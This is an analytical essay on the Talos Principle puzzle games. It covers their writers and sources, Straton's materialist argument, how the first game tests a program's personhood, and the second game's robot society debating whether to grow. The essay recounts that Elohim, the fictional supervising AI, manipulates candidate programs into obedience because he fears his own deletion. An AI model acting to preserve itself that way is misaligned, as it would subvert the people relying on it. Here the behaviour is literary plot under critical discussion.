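# The Talos Principle games: machines as persons after human extinction

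## The games and the argument they are named after

*The Talos Principle* is a series of first-person puzzle games by Croteam, a studio in Zagreb, Croatia. The player controls a robot in ruins full of force fields, gun turrets and beams of light, and arranges boxes, jammers and reflectors to open the way forward. The story is about thinking machines that outlive the human race and inherit its culture. The first game tells it mostly through old emails and philosophical fragments on computer terminals, a dead scientist's voice recordings, messages that earlier robots painted on walls, and typed arguments with a sceptical program called Milton. Players can skip nearly all of this material. Jonas Kyratzes, one of the first game's two writers, said in Cane and Rinse's interview *A look inside The Talos Principle with Jonas Kyratzes* that the story was "underneath the gameplay, waiting to be dug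 up".

Croteam and its publisher, Devolver Digital, released the first game in December 2014 and an expansion, *Road to Gehenna*, in July 2015. *The Talos Principle 2* followed in November 2023, its expansion *Road to Elysium* in 2024, and *Reawakened*, a remake of the first game with an added chapter, in April 2025. On 3 December 2026, the companies announced that the third and last game will come out on 11 March 2027 (Gematsu, *The Talos Principle III adds Xbox Series version, launches March 11, 2027*, 2026). Verena Kyratzes, who writes the series with her husband Jonas, says in Digitally Downloaded's *Q & A* that the first game deals with birth, the second with life, and the third with death and immortality.

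### Puzzles first, story second

*The Talos Principle* began as work on a shooter, not as a philosophical project. Croteam was known for *Serious Sam*, a series of shooters about time travel and huge crowds of aliens, and around 2012 it was supposed to be making the fourth. The designers wanted a better way to hold players back than having them find a red key for a red door. Verena Kyratzes told Hilliard (2026), in *The Conscientious Conclusion*, that the designers enjoyed the alternatives so much that they started building a whole game on them and "kind of forgot that it was supposed to be a Serious Sam".

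Damjan Mravunac of Croteam told ANIMAL New York that the team had designed most of the puzzles, some of them in LEGO, before it brought in the writers Tom Jubert and Jonas Kyratzes. Jubert, a philosophy graduate, had written *The Swapper*, a 2013 puzzle game about bodies and souls, and got the job because a Croteam level designer liked it. He proposed Kyratzes as a partner. Years before, Jubert had published a two-part essay on *The Infinite Ocean*, a short adventure game by Kyratzes about an artificial mind. According to Electron Dance, a games criticism site that interviewed both writers, Croteam supplied some themes (artificial intelligence, humanity) and an interest in the Garden of Eden, and the two pitched stories to fit the existing puzzles. Jubert's first pitches were much less biblical. In one of them, the virtual world was a sort of futuristic version of Encarta, Microsoft's old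 digital encyclopedia, decaying on the internet.

The credits list Kyratzes as the writer of the spoken dialogue and the fixed texts on the terminals, and Jubert as the writer of the interactive conversations and the wall messages. Jubert told Electron Dance that the wall messages were at first mostly Kyratzes's responsibility, and for a long time amounted to a handful of fairly random lines for each character. Jubert built them into stories near the end of development. The argument that gives the series its name is a fixed text, so it is Kyratzes's work if the credits are a fair guide. Verena Kyratzes joined for the sequel, and Game Rant interviewed the couple as a writing team shortly after its launch. All three are writing the third game.

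Kyratzes described the first game to Kill Screen as a "humanist retelling of the Garden of Eden story", and told Couture (2015), in *The designer is god--or the devil--in The Talos Principle*, that Eden is a perfect fit for a story about creating a new intelligence. In the game's garden, the godlike voice of Elohim, the program that oversees the virtual world, forbids one thing, which a serpent named Milton recommends. Kyratzes chose the Hebrew name Elohim because many scholars think it is a plural left over from a time of many gods. Milton shares a name with the poet of *Paradise Lost*, which Kyratzes counts among the main sources. Another is William Blake's *The Marriage of Heaven and Hell*, which he values because neither side in it is simply right.

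Jubert (2014) gave a different list in *Your first look at The Talos Principle*, naming Philip K. Dick's science fiction as the closest match for the game's general motif and mentioning ideas from thinkers ranging from Plato to Daniel Dennett. Kyratzes adds Carl Sagan, the Marxist tradition and above all Olaf Stapledon, whose novel *Star Maker* he recommends over everything else. Copyright kept Stapledon's work off the game's terminals. They do include G. K. Chesterton, a Christian apologist with whom Kyratzes disagrees about ninety per cent of the time, so a player who reads everything will also read writers who would have hated the game's philosophy.

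### How humanity ends

In the games' shared backstory, a warming climate thaws the permafrost and releases a dormant virus, for which nobody finds a cure. The virus kills only primates, according to the plot guide in Indie Game Culture's *The Talos Principle 2*, which is why the robots in the sequel can keep cats. Artificial intelligence plays no part in the disaster, and the last human is long dead by the time a machine is fit to walk out into the world. This choice partly reflects the studio's outlook. Davor Hunski, Croteam's creative chief, complains in Gamereactor's *Croteam on how The Talos Principle was "a happy accident"* that fiction about AI has been unfairly gloomy.

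With little time left, a group of researchers gathers as much human knowledge as it can into an archive. Alexandra Drennan, a young scientist in the group, starts a companion project to produce somebody who could read it. "How do you solve a problem that extends past your own lifespan?" she asks in a line quoted by Indie Game Culture. Her answer is to set up a simulation in which the solution will come about without her. This virtual world breeds and tests generations of programs until one is fit for a robot body waiting in the laboratory. GamesRadar+'s *How this open-world puzzle game classic helped us come to terms* suggests that one might put the whole enterprise down to "sheer ego", a possibility that also worries Drennan.

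If being human means having a human body, Drennan's project saves only humanity's library. It makes sense as a rescue only if what mattered about people can also exist in a machine. She names the project Talos because that possibility interests her.

### Straton's argument

The player finds the argument on an early terminal, in a short text with the date 260 BCE and the name of Straton of Stageira. Stageira was a real town, the birthplace of Aristotle. Straton is an invention. Talos comes from genuine Greek myth, where he is the bronze giant who guards Crete. The full text is on The Talos Principle Wiki, and its reasoning comes apart into these steps:

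1. Talos was a made thing, of bronze, with a single vein that held a fluid like blood.
2. He moved of his own volition, spoke and could be spoken to, and had wishes and desires.
3. When the fluid drained out he died, as a man dies when he loses his blood.
4. So Talos had all the essential properties of a man.
5. Nothing drove him except the plan of his construction and the interaction of his materials according to the principles of nature.
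6. So a machine may have all the properties of a man.
7. Therefore a man may also be seen as a machine.

Straton concedes that this contradicts every school of metaphysics, but adds that "even the most faithful philosopher cannot live without his blood."

This is the Talos principle. People arguing about thinking machines usually take the human being as the standard and ask whether the machine meets it. Straton instead uses the machine to reconsider what a human being is. He is arguing for materialism, the view that a mind is nothing more than physical parts and their workings.

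The last step of the argument isn't logically valid. A clockwork watch and a quartz watch both tell the time, but that doesn't mean the quartz watch contains a mainspring. Likewise, a man and a bronze giant might share every property on Straton's list for different reasons, the giant because of his construction and the man because of a soul. But Straton only writes that a man "may" be seen as a machine, and the argument gives some support to that weaker claim. If construction alone can produce speech and desire, then a man's speech and desire aren't evidence that he is anything more than his construction. A materialist can then get most of the way to his conclusion by adding that we shouldn't believe in souls that explain nothing.

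The dispute is over whether souls explain anything, and it depends on what Straton means by a wish. An onlooker can check that Talos moves and speaks. If "had wishes" means only that he acted as a creature with wishes would act, the claim is fair, but then it is false that he had everything essential to a man, because a man also feels his wants. If it means that Talos felt them too, the story assumes Straton's conclusion, because his opponents deny that a bronze thing with an inner life could exist.

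Materialists usually answer that nobody has ever inspected another person's feelings either. People credit each other with an inner life because of how they talk and behave, so accepting that evidence from a human but not from a bronze machine looks like prejudice. This argument is decent but weaker than it sounds, because people also know that others have the same kind of body and grew up in the same kind of way, and neither is true of Talos. A bolder materialist will say that a wish simply *is* the inner state that makes a creature pursue a thing, persist when something blocks it and stop once it has succeeded, so a Talos with such states lacks nothing. But this shows that Talos has feelings only if one already accepts the materialist account of what feelings are. Shared behaviour is still evidence of shared experience, perhaps good evidence, but it doesn't prove it.

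The line about blood shows that a man depends on his blood to live, but it doesn't show that he is purely physical. A violinist can't perform without a violin, but the violin isn't part of her. Someone who believes in souls can accept that people die without blood and say that the soul needs a working body to act in the world.

Here, though, the materialist has a much better reply. We can break a violin and still meet the violinist, but nobody has produced a mind that is still active after its body has gone. Even while a person is alive, fever, drink or a blow to the head can change what he remembers, wants and thinks is right, which is odd if the body is only an instrument that the real person plays. This isn't a proof, since a dualist (someone who holds that mind and body are separate things) can always say that the instrument distorts the player too, but it is a stronger case than anything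 Straton offers.

The principle itself can be read as claiming either that the mind depends on matter or that it is nothing but matter. Kill Screen takes the first, more modest reading, in which ideas rest on the material world, and justice, beauty or consciousness will fade if that support is removed. Kyratzes means more than that, and told Cane and Rinse that Straton's principle is all about philosophical materialism. The fact that people can bleed to death is enough to establish the first reading but not the second.

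The first game has a better illustration of dependence than the giant. Kyratzes told Kill Screen that one sign of Elohim's madness is a refrain he mutters: "The dam will not break, the Talos Principle does not apply." The computer that runs the simulation uses hydroelectric power. Elohim talks of eternity, but he knows he needs the dam as a man needs his blood.

Straton claims to know what Talos was made of and is unconcerned with who made him, but the ancient versions of the myth disagree about whether anyone did. Santos's *The Talos Principle*, a peer-reviewed database entry on the game and its classical sources, compares them. In Simonides, Talos is an automaton that the god Hephaestus made and gave to King Minos. In Apollonius, who tells the story of the Argonauts at length, he is the last of a race of bronze men who sprang from an ash tree. Straton cites "the tale of the Argonauts" as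 his evidence that Talos had desires, but if he means Apollonius's version, the Talos in it is not a machine.

Even a tidy myth would not prove much. A materialist might answer that it doesn't have to, because Straton is running a thought experiment. Opponents say that a machine with wishes is a contradiction in terms, yet audiences have followed the story of Talos for centuries without noticing one. But audiences can miss a contradiction, just as they could follow a story about a scholar who discovers the largest prime number, which does not exist. The materialist would probably do better to drop Talos and argue from actual human bodies, where the evidence is.

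### "Biological machines"

Kyratzes also emphasizes human bodies. He told Digitally Downloaded in 2026 that the games use artificial intelligence to discuss "what it means that we are biological machines", and he set aside the question of what would happen if a machine became intelligent. He told Hilliard (2026), in *The Talos Principle III's Writers On Generative AI*, that the series is "not really about AI" and uses it as a way to talk about materialism.

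The record mostly supports Kyratzes's account of his purpose, though a suspicious reader might think he is backing away from a subject that has become awkward. He said much the same to Cane and Rinse when only the first game was under discussion, and Straton's text, which dates from 2014, ends with the man and his blood. But he is describing his own purpose, and other people at Croteam had different ones. Artificial intelligence was among the themes the studio gave its writers at the start, and Hunski told Gamereactor that the team had long wanted to show the positive side of AI.

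The two subjects are harder to separate than Kyratzes's wording suggests. Suppose Straton is right and a man is a machine. A man is also a person, someone who thinks and chooses and to whom others owe consideration. Then at least one kind of machine is a person, and being a machine can't by itself disqualify anything. That inference is valid, though the steps that lead up to it are less secure. But it doesn't show which machines are persons, and Drennan would not live to meet any of the candidates, so she had to build something that could identify them.

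## How the first game tests whether a program is a person

The best-known test for a thinking machine needs a living human judge. In the version that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, the judge talks with something out of sight, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell it from a person. Bosman (2020), in *The turning of Turing's tables*, an essay in the theological journal Limina, describes this Turing test as both a landmark of AI research and a stock device of novels, films and games. Drennan couldn't use it because nobody would be left to judge by the time one of her programs could hold a conversation. The simulation therefore has to judge each program by what it does.

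### Puzzles and a prohibition

The game opens on a cloudy sky, with text showing that a "child program" is loading. The program wakes among Roman ruins, and a deep voice introduces itself as Elohim, its maker. At the first gate the simulation runs a "logic check", which Steiner's online honours thesis, *Playtesting Philosophy*, goes through line by line. The program picks up a jammer, a device that disables force fields and weapons, and the screen displays a confirmation of "subject/object interaction". It gets past a floating mine and earns OKs for spatial awareness and predictive capacity. Steiner compares this to the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of how infants discover objects. A program that has blown up once will recognise the mine's beeping the next time and look for a jammer.

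More than 120 puzzles follow, in Roman, Egyptian and medieval settings. Solving most of them earns the program a sigil, a block shaped like a Tetris piece, and it fits sigils together to unlock new areas and tools. Elohim lets the program go anywhere in these worlds except the tower in the middle, warning, "For in the day that you do, you shall surely die." In Genesis, God gives Adam nearly the same warning about the tree of knowledge.

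Drennan explains the puzzles in her recordings, which The Talos Principle Wiki transcribes. She says that every human society has had games, and that a person alone with a knotted rope will unravel it for fun. The puzzles are therefore meant to measure both intelligence and the urge to use it when nothing requires it. The team also used puzzles because it was short of time and was building the future "out of old video game code and half-finished research projects".

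A program could solve every puzzle and still do only what it was told. Drennan thought that intelligence included questioning the assumptions one is given, and that if the simulation left this out, "all we'll create is a really effective slave." So the last part of the test is an independence check, which a program passes only by disobeying Elohim and climbing the tower.

Elohim has a reason to want every candidate to fail. He began as management software, and Bosman explains that his name combines the Extended Lifespan computer (EL), its server 0, and the Holistic Integration Manager (HIM) that runs there. Over what may be thousands of years, he became self-aware and fond of existing. A successful program would end the simulation and Elohim with it, so he coaxes the candidates into obeying.

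When a program obeys to the end, the system keeps the settings that worked, changes the rest at random and starts a new version. Earlier versions left messages on the walls in QR codes that the current program can read. More than thirty of these versions have names, and several left epitaphs that give the cause of termination. A program called 1w/Faith lost its faith in Elohim, and D0G gave up in disgust at the whole exercise. Sheep solved the puzzles and reached the top of the tower, but then couldn't decide whether it was doing the right thing. It isn't clear whether all these programs ran one after another. Kyratzes told Electron Dance that he imagined some parts of the simulation running in parallel and others in sequence, and compared the resulting "tangled mess" to evolution.

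Each new program can read notes on the walls from everyone who took the test before it, which exams don't normally allow. The terminals add passages from human writers such as Cicero, all long dead by then. Kill Screen bases its reading of the game on those passages and suggests that the game can be seen as a revision of the Turing test. On that reading, whether a machine can think like a human matters less than whether it is in the same position as humans, as the latest of many generations, able to draw on the thoughts of the dead.

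### Milton's questionnaire

The terminals open onto what is left of the archive, much of it corrupt. To see more, the program needs an administrator's account, and the Milton Library Assistant offers one to any user who can prove that they aren't a bot. The proof is a questionnaire. Some of it is arithmetic and logic, and some of it goes like this:

| Question or statement | Possible answers |
|---|---|
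| What best describes a person? | A human being; a citizen; a rational animal; a being of negative entropy; a problem-solving system |
| What is your subjective response to this image: ^_^ | They include a face and a mountain |
| Persons are under no authority except one they consent to | Agree or disagree |
| We ought to maximise the liberty of persons | Agree or disagree |
| You find a man dying of thirst in the desert. What do you do? | They include killing him and collecting his blood in a flask |

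Each answer about persons includes some things and excludes others. "A human being" excludes the program filling in the form, though it may not have realised that yet. "A citizen" also excludes it, since the garden has no state, as does "a rational animal", unless a robot is an animal. "A being of negative entropy" means roughly a thing that keeps itself in order while its surroundings run down, which would include bacteria. "A problem-solving system" includes the program and describes what the puzzles measure, but it could also include a chess computer.

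The game stores the player's answers under labels and checks later answers against them. The simplest check concerns the question about the little face. If a player answers "a face" or "a mountain", which describes the picture when the question asked for a feeling, the results include a criticism for giving an objective response to a subjective question. Other checks come hours later. For example, a player may agree that persons are under no authority they haven't consented to, but not that anyone's liberty or quality of life ought to be maximised. Much later, Milton asks why the player is so determined to escape, and one available answer is that there is a way the world should be and this isn't it. Because that answer doesn't fit the earlier ones, Milton wonders aloud where this sudden heroism came from. With different earlier answers, he would have admitted that the player was being consistent.

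Milton has found views that are in tension but don't contradict each other. A person can reject all authority, have no interest in maximising anything, and still think the world is badly arranged. But most people would have to stop and work out how their views fit together, and Milton's job is to make them do that.

A player whose answers never clash gets no account either. Bosman quotes the verdict: "lack of conflict indicates possible bot." This is a joke about a test that nobody can pass, but it contains a sensible idea. People pick up their opinions over many years from parents, friends, books and bad experiences, and rarely check one against another, so a perfectly consistent set looks designed. The test would still be hopeless at detecting machines, because a program that answered at random would contradict itself constantly, while a careful philosopher might never do so.

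How someone responds to hearing about the contradiction would reveal more, and the later conversations let the player show this. The player can say that consciousness is made of neurons, the soul, some non-physical thing or some complex physical system, and Milton attacks whichever answer they choose. If they choose a complex physical system, he brings up a string of tin cans, and a player who feels sure that a computer is different has to explain how. Jubert had Plato's *Republic* in mind when he wrote these exchanges. He thinks of Milton as Thrasymachus, the cynic who attacks everyone else's account of justice, and leaves the role of Socrates open to the player. Milton is as bad as Thrasymachus at defending a view of his own, and he can't defend his position if the player starts questioning him.

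According to The Talos Principle Wiki's *Milton*, Milton became cynical after he read the entire archive, couldn't reconcile what humans had written in it, and decided that everything was false. He saw in humanity the same inconsistency he sees in the player, and took it as proof that nobody knows anything. In the last conversation, the player can disagree and stand by earlier claims. One of these is that computers cannot be persons, even though the player's character is itself a computer program.

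### Three endings

Once the puzzles are done, Elohim invites the program through "the gates of eternity" to what he alone, for his own reasons, calls paradise. The program steps onto a cloud, passes through golden doors and types "/eternalize". Elohim praises it as a "beloved servant". The on-screen text, which Bosman reproduces, reads "Child independence check. FAILED!", and the player starts again from the beginning as the next version of the program.

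Players reach the second ending by solving an extra set of especially hard puzzles and finding a secret entrance in the tower. Their program becomes one of Elohim's messengers and stays in the simulation to give hints to its successors. It may be the best puzzle-solver of its generation, yet it ends up in service, which is roughly what Drennan feared. Its service has some value, since one of its hints may help a later program get out, but it has used its ability to make itself agreeable to a system it could have left.

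In the third ending, the program climbs and, near the top, meets two others who also defied Elohim and got stuck: the Shepherd, who helps it, and Samsara, who thinks the world of puzzles is all that matters now and gets in its way. (Croteam had simply told the writers that the last level would have a good robot and a bad robot, Jubert said to Electron Dance.) At the summit the check reads "PASSED!" and Elohim confesses: "You were always meant to defy me." He adds that he was scared and wanted to live forever, then gives way, praying to the program with a line from the Lord's Prayer, "May your will be done". The simulation deletes itself, and the program wakes in a robot body and walks out into a green, empty world.

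In the game, disobedience in a sense revives the human race, whereas in most Christian readings of Eden it brings death on the race. Bosman notes an old precedent in the Ophites and some other Gnostic groups, who saw the serpent as a hero for awakening people. He reads the game as proposing that the ability to disobey is the essence of being human, and uses this to argue that three parties pass a Turing test. Elohim passes because players take a while to discover that he is software, and because he dreads his own destruction. The child program passes because players also take a while to discover that the character they control is a machine. The player passes by defying Elohim, but only in retrospect, after seeing both the gates and the tower, and the player is the only judge.

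The first two claims stretch Turing's idea a long way. His judge knows that one of the parties may be a machine and tries to identify it, while a new player has no such suspicion. Kyratzes wrote Elohim's lines, so it is unsurprising that they sound like a person's. Bosman also concedes in a footnote that many players realize early that the character is a machine, because its robot hands are visible. The claim about the player is more interesting, but it relies on a different test. Turing's machine passes by being indistinguishable from a human, whereas this player passes by doing what no earlier version managed.

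### A rebellion that somebody planned

Disobedience is a questionable test of free will when the testers want the program to disobey. In a retrospective for the magazine Edge, republished by GamesRadar+, Jon Bailes asks whether anyone shows free will by taking a path that was "dangled in front of you". The simulation includes a tower, a ban that draws attention to it, and a serpent that argues against the ban. Players have even less claim to be rebels, since they climb the tower because they expect a better story there. Schmidt writes in *Being Replaced in The Talos Principle* that the more God forbade the tower, the more Schmidt wanted to see it, enough to look up puzzle solutions on YouTube.

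The weaker half of the complaint is that Drennan wanted the program to climb the tower. If a teacher deliberately writes a mistake on the board, hoping a pupil will object, the pupil who does has still thought for herself, as long as she didn't know it was deliberate. The program likewise doesn't know that Drennan wanted it to climb. For all it can tell, the voice made the world and will kill the program for climbing.

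The way the simulation arranges the climb is harder to excuse. If it keeps changing settings at random for thousands of years, some program will eventually go up the tower, whether or not it has thought about anything. A program that happened to dislike orders would pass, and so would one that believed everything Milton told it, as 1w/Faith once believed everything from Elohim. If Straton is right and people are machines too, their choices also result from their construction and circumstances, so a program's choice can't be dismissed as unfree just because it has causes. A materialist who wants to keep free will has to find it in something like acting on reasons one has weighed, and the check can't detect a program's reasons.

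Kyratzes had answered a related question years earlier, when Electron Dance asked him whether a test that requires the overthrow of God is meant to produce atheists. He said that it was less about rejecting Elohim than about "questioning him, doubting him". The player does solve the puzzles as instructed, after all, and much of what Elohim says is true. Kyratzes wanted a path that is "neither Milton's blind nihilism nor Elohim's blind faith".

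This is a better standard than disobedience. It disqualifies the contrarian and Milton's disciple, and it matches Drennan's recording, which is about questioning assumptions and never mentions breaking rules. But the simulation doesn't enforce it. A player can make the climb after erasing Milton at Elohim's request, arguing him to a standstill, or agreeing that nothing is true and taking him along. Jubert thinks that the player who takes Milton along has gone too far and slid into nihilism, but that player still sees "PASSED!" on the screen. The climb is long and difficult, and Sheep lost its nerve despite being able enough, so finishing does at least take some conviction, though possibly the wrong one.

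### Ability, independence and experience

A program could have all the ability and independence that Drennan asked for and still feel nothing, and the test would not detect this. Croteam had an example in Bot, a program it used during development to check that the puzzles still worked. Bot watched a human solve each puzzle, repeated the main steps, and finished the whole game in an hour or less, using cheats to get past anything that went wrong. Nobody took Bot for a person, but it was copying solutions rather than finding them. A program that found them would only be cleverer than Bot, and Bailes suspects that advanced AI could easily master the spatial and mathematical side of the puzzles. Defiance would show independence as well, but neither cleverness nor independence is the same as having an inner life. The test therefore does not resolve Straton's difficulty about whether Talos felt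 his wishes.

Drennan saw some of this. In one recording on The Talos Principle Wiki, she wonders whether a machine with her knowledge and abilities would be her, or even human, and asks, "What if I'm making too many assumptions?" She then goes back to work because there is no time. Schmidt finds that an Eden story plus advanced spatial reasoning "leaves something to be desired" as an account of what makes a robot human. Schmidt also objects that the game is about who gets to be human but never mentions the people whom colonisers excluded from that category, even though a whole section is modelled on North Africa.

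The plot gives another reason not to treat the check as the border of personhood, because the programs that fail it already seem to be persons. 1w/Faith has a religious crisis. Sheep agonises. The Shepherd writes that the earliest generations had only processing and no emotion, which implies that later ones had more. Elohim, who never undergoes the check, is terrified of dying. If they are persons, as their behaviour suggests, then the check picks one heir from many persons rather than separating persons from things.

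### The minds that don't get out

The project is much harder to admire if the failed programs can feel. Electron Dance calls what they go through "mental torture", and notes that the wall messages thin out towards the end because fewer programs make it that far. The Shepherd sacrifices itself so that the player's program can finish, and the deletion at the end may destroy thousands more programs in storage. The critic suspects that Drennan's team did not foresee this and assumed that only the successful program would feel anything.

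Elohim is the hardest of them to classify, because he is a victim of the test but also kept it going. Kyratzes told Electron Dance that he left this ambiguous on purpose. Elohim is an obstacle to the player's program, but to Elohim himself "the whole God thing is more than an act", and his lines deliberately echo Jesus's moments of doubt. His fear may have endangered the project or accidentally made him a better examiner than anyone intended. Drennan, who expects nothing after death, says in her last recording, as she is dying, that it was good to be human. Elohim reaches a similar acceptance only in his last minute.

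*In the Beginning*, the chapter added in *Reawakened*, is about the people who created the simulation. PC Gamer's *The Talos Principle Reawakened goes back to the beginning for a touching coda* places it during a trial of the simulation, while Drennan and most of her team are still alive. Devolver Digital's *The Talos Principle Reawakened* (2025) describes her facing "profound existential questions" as she runs this first critical test. In the original game, Drennan is long dead by the time the player hears her doubts. In one late recording, she admits that the system has flaws and that she no longer has the strength to check the code. The new chapter shows her asking questions when she could still have acted on the answers.

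*Road to Gehenna*, the 2015 expansion, follows some of the programs that the test left behind. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Wot I Think* places it alongside the events of the main game, in another part of the same failing computer. The player is Uriel, one of Elohim's messengers. Elohim, who now seems to have many regrets, sends Uriel to free the programs in Gehenna before the servers stop. Each program sits alone in a cell with a terminal. With nothing else to do, they have built a small civilisation on a message board. Kill Screen's *Road to Gehenna is the harrowing of an online hell* describes them writing text games, researching the past and discussing cats. They know humans only from fragments, and they disagree about what humans were like. They also disagree about Uriel, since some doubt that they want to be rescued.

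The rescue consists of uploading each program's knowledge and memories into the one that passed the test. The programs in Gehenna haven't passed it and aren't asked to. After Uriel has freed seventeen of them, the oldest inmate, Admin, confesses to manipulating the others to keep the peace, and may ask Uriel to delete the evidence. A player who has solved enough of the hardest puzzles can also free Admin. Only one place is left by then, and Uriel needs it too, so at least one of them has to stay behind.

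## The robot civilisation of the second game

Nobody in *The Talos Principle 2* has to prove that they are a person. The program that passed Drennan's test took the name Athena and founded a city with twelve robot companions. Centuries later, every new citizen still wakes from a dream of ruins and puzzles with Elohim in charge, but the dream is only a start-up routine, as Elohim openly admits. According to TV Tropes' *Characters / The Talos Principle 2*, the robot Yaqut was so bad at the puzzles that Elohim thought he was defective, but the city still took him in. He works as a scavenger, collects antique bottles and keeps a badly behaved cat.

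The writers deliberately moved on from the first game's question. In Game Rant's *The Talos Principle 2 Interview*, Jonas Kyratzes says that the first game had dealt with it so thoroughly that returning to it would have felt like making the same game again. He wanted to know where someone fits in after being born, and how they live with everyone else. Slant Magazine's *The Talos Principle 2 Review* describes the change as a move from what it means to be human to what it means to be part of a society.

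### New Jerusalem and the Goal

The founders of the robots' city, New Jerusalem, aimed for a population of one thousand, which its citizens call the Goal. The player controls 1k, the robot whose awakening completes it. During the celebrations, a giant apparition of Prometheus, the Titan who stole fire for mankind, speaks of further challenges until another figure, Pandora, cuts him off. Sensors detect a distant surge of energy, and the city sends an expedition to the island it came from. 1k gets a place partly because 1k is too new to have joined a faction. When the others ask 1k to settle the city's great questions, the player can usually reply that 1k is only a few hours old and shouldn't have to.

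New Jerusalem is comfortable but in decline. TV Tropes' *The Talos Principle 2* explains that 1k can't go into deep water because the city is short of waterproofing materials, and the player's essay *From the Archives* mentions a labour strike over ecological limits on power. The residents put a good deal of effort into remembering the past. GamingTrend's *The Talos Principle 2 review* calls the city "basically a big museum", and PC Gamer's *The Talos Principle 2 review* mentions a heart-wrenching memorial to all the cats the robots have loved and lost.

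Athena left long ago. Many citizens revere her as the Founder, and some expect her to return and put things right. The most devout, Thecla, keeps her faith even after the expedition learns that Athena never wanted to be a messiah. Athena had tried to stop the worship, and she left mainly because it continued.

The Founder's followers also made more of the Goal than she intended. She had chosen a thousand robots because it was a round number within reach, and she never meant it as a limit. Her admirers turned it into a commandment, and a few people, including the mayor, Hermanubis, encouraged them because it gave the city's leaders control over growth. The robots therefore can't justify stopping at a thousand by saying the Founder required it, though they might still have good reasons of their own for stopping.

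### Why the robots call themselves human

Athena chose to keep the name "human" for her kind. Jonas Kyratzes told Game Rant that a robot can be human "in the sense of being part of human civilization", and he told Hilliard that the characters see themselves as humanity's descendants. People designed the first robots, and the robots learned most of what they know from human writing. Athena also chose to speak with Drennan's voice.

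The writers also give the robots a human inner life. In Engadget's *Talos Principle 2 and the quiet subversion of optimistic sci-fi*, Jonas Kyratzes calls this the premise: "Let's say the robots are human and they're capable of love." He presents it as an assumption for exploring ideas, and the sequel does no more than the first game to prove that a machine can feel.

There are obvious objections to the robots calling themselves human. They have no biological needs, their personalities come from adjustable software, and none of them has ever met a human being. The robots' own misgivings are more often moral. They blame the old humans for the disaster that killed them, and calling themselves human means taking on that record. Croteam's page for the game lists "renouncing humanity altogether" among the positions open to the player.

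A robot that thinks and chooses is a person whether or not it calls itself human, but the case for the Goal depends to some extent on whether the robots are human. Eurogamer's *The Talos Principle 2 review* presents the fear behind the limit as a question about whether these robots are doomed to repeat humanity's mistakes. That fear is more reasonable if they are human in some important way, because otherwise humanity's record is weak evidence about how they will behave. However, that record also includes building the archive and the project that saved it.

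### Whether to grow

Hermanubis believes the robots should stay in New Jerusalem and do no harm outside it. He lets the expedition go to find out whether the island is a threat, on condition that its members don't pursue the technology there. He appoints the cautious Alcatraz as first officer to restrain the expedition's impulsive leader, Byron. Alcatraz lost his legs in the explosion that destroyed New Alexandria and feels partly responsible for it. He brings up the explosion whenever the others get too hopeful about what they have found.

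Pandora turns the same worry into a general rule that it is wrong for humans to strive for more than nature has given them, because anything they create may destroy more than it can protect. The rule is unworkable, since it would also forbid repairing a leaking roof. But the caution behind it is sensible, because a society that has grown too slowly can speed up later, whereas the old humans had no chance to try again.

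Byron and the expedition's engineer, Melville, reply that staying put isn't safe either. Byron says that poor maintenance causes accidents in New Jerusalem, but people only pay attention to the ones outside. Melville, who has to keep the power on, thinks that refusing to extract more resources causes more problems than it solves. This is the best argument for growth, because it removes the safe option that caution seemed to offer. The blog post *The Talos Principle 2* (2024) on Separate Concerns highlights a speech from this camp about how people come to accept "a future where things just keep getting slightly worse every day".

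Prometheus makes the grander argument that people should go to the stars just to see what is there, because nature merely exists until somebody finds it beautiful. Even if he is right about beauty, that is a reason for somebody to go and look, and it doesn't settle whether there should be a thousand robots or a billion.

Lifthrasir, one of Athena's first companions, objects to comfort more than to the limit. He has left the city with his students to wander the Earth, and in his recordings he calls spiritual peace "a vile and cowardly surrender to oblivion". He hopes they will come back with a wiser view of civilisation after some time among the dunes.

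The robots don't age, and Verena Kyratzes told Game Rant that the Goal is an especially bad idea for a society whose members essentially live forever. One reason could be that if hardly anyone dies, a city with a fixed population will hardly ever have another child. Alcatraz could answer that every birth then permanently increases the population, so it is more important to decide in advance where to stop.

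A third apparition, the Sphinx, questions 1k about human folly and the search for knowledge without taking a side. The expedition eventually discovers that all three figures come from Athena's mind. Prometheus represents her hope, Pandora her fear and the Sphinx her doubt. So although both camps want the Founder's authority behind them, Athena never settled the matter herself.

### Miranda and the machine

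The island holds a pyramid so large that the robots call it the Megastructure. Around it they find devices that make matter out of energy and move a mind from one body to another. Melville works out that the site produces enough power for two New Jerusalems, which is very tempting because the city has an energy crisis.

Athena built the machine on the island after she left the city. She and Cornelius, another of the first companions, made a child, Miranda, and the three of them spent decades on a research programme called Noema. It led Athena to a theory of everything, a complete account of the laws of physics. In the story, anyone who has this theory can bend those laws. In trial 5358, negligence caused an explosion that killed Miranda. Grieving, Athena connected herself to the machine, hoping at first to use it for the good of the city, and got stuck in a loop. Her dreams now generate the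 island's strange buildings and the apparitions. Midway through the expedition, Byron rushes to a terminal and gets stuck too, and Pandora drives the others away, telling them they will never be ready.

The recordings Athena left behind also change how the citizens see her. The essay *Three Particle Beings* describes connecting with her "not because she was the Founder, but because she was Athena" while listening to her joy at her daughter's progress and then to her grief.

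Both camps can use Miranda's death to support their case. Pandora's side can argue that the most capable person alive was working with her own family on something she understood better than anyone, and it still went wrong. The other side can say that carelessness killed Miranda and that better procedure would prevent it from happening again. They can also point out that the machine preserved her. She was connected to it when the explosion destroyed her body, and a player who solves the twelve hardest puzzles can bring her back. Her rescue weakens Pandora's argument, but it does little to recommend the technology, because nobody seems to have planned it. Alcatraz could fairly ask what would happen to a future victim who wasn't connected.

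Apejron (2024), in *Reason I hate The Theory of Everything Machine plot device in TTP2*, complains that Athena says she can calculate anything except human behaviour, which would put minds outside physics and so contradict the Talos principle. That doesn't follow, because a wholly physical creature can be impossible to predict if tiny differences in its state have large effects, or if it hears the prediction and decides to do the opposite. Apejron makes a better political complaint, that the robots don't solve their problems together. Athena solves physics in secret and 1k alone decides what to do about it, which is an awkward ending for a story about how a society should govern itself.

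### What the player decides

After the team frees Byron, an electrical surge knocks 1k out for several weeks. When 1k wakes, the mayor may be Hermanubis, Byron or a third candidate, Rand, depending on what the player has said in conversations and posted on the city's social network. On the Epic Games Store's achievement list, 22 per cent of players have helped to elect Byron, 11 per cent have kept the status quo and 1 per cent have helped to elect Rand. Many players never get that far, and one player can collect several results, so these figures aren't vote shares.

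1k goes back to rescue Athena whoever is in charge, and a single reply to her determines what happens to the machine. Destructoid describes the choices, and players listed the resulting scenes in a Steam discussion, Fishytza's *[SPOILERS] Are there more than 3 endings?* (2023).

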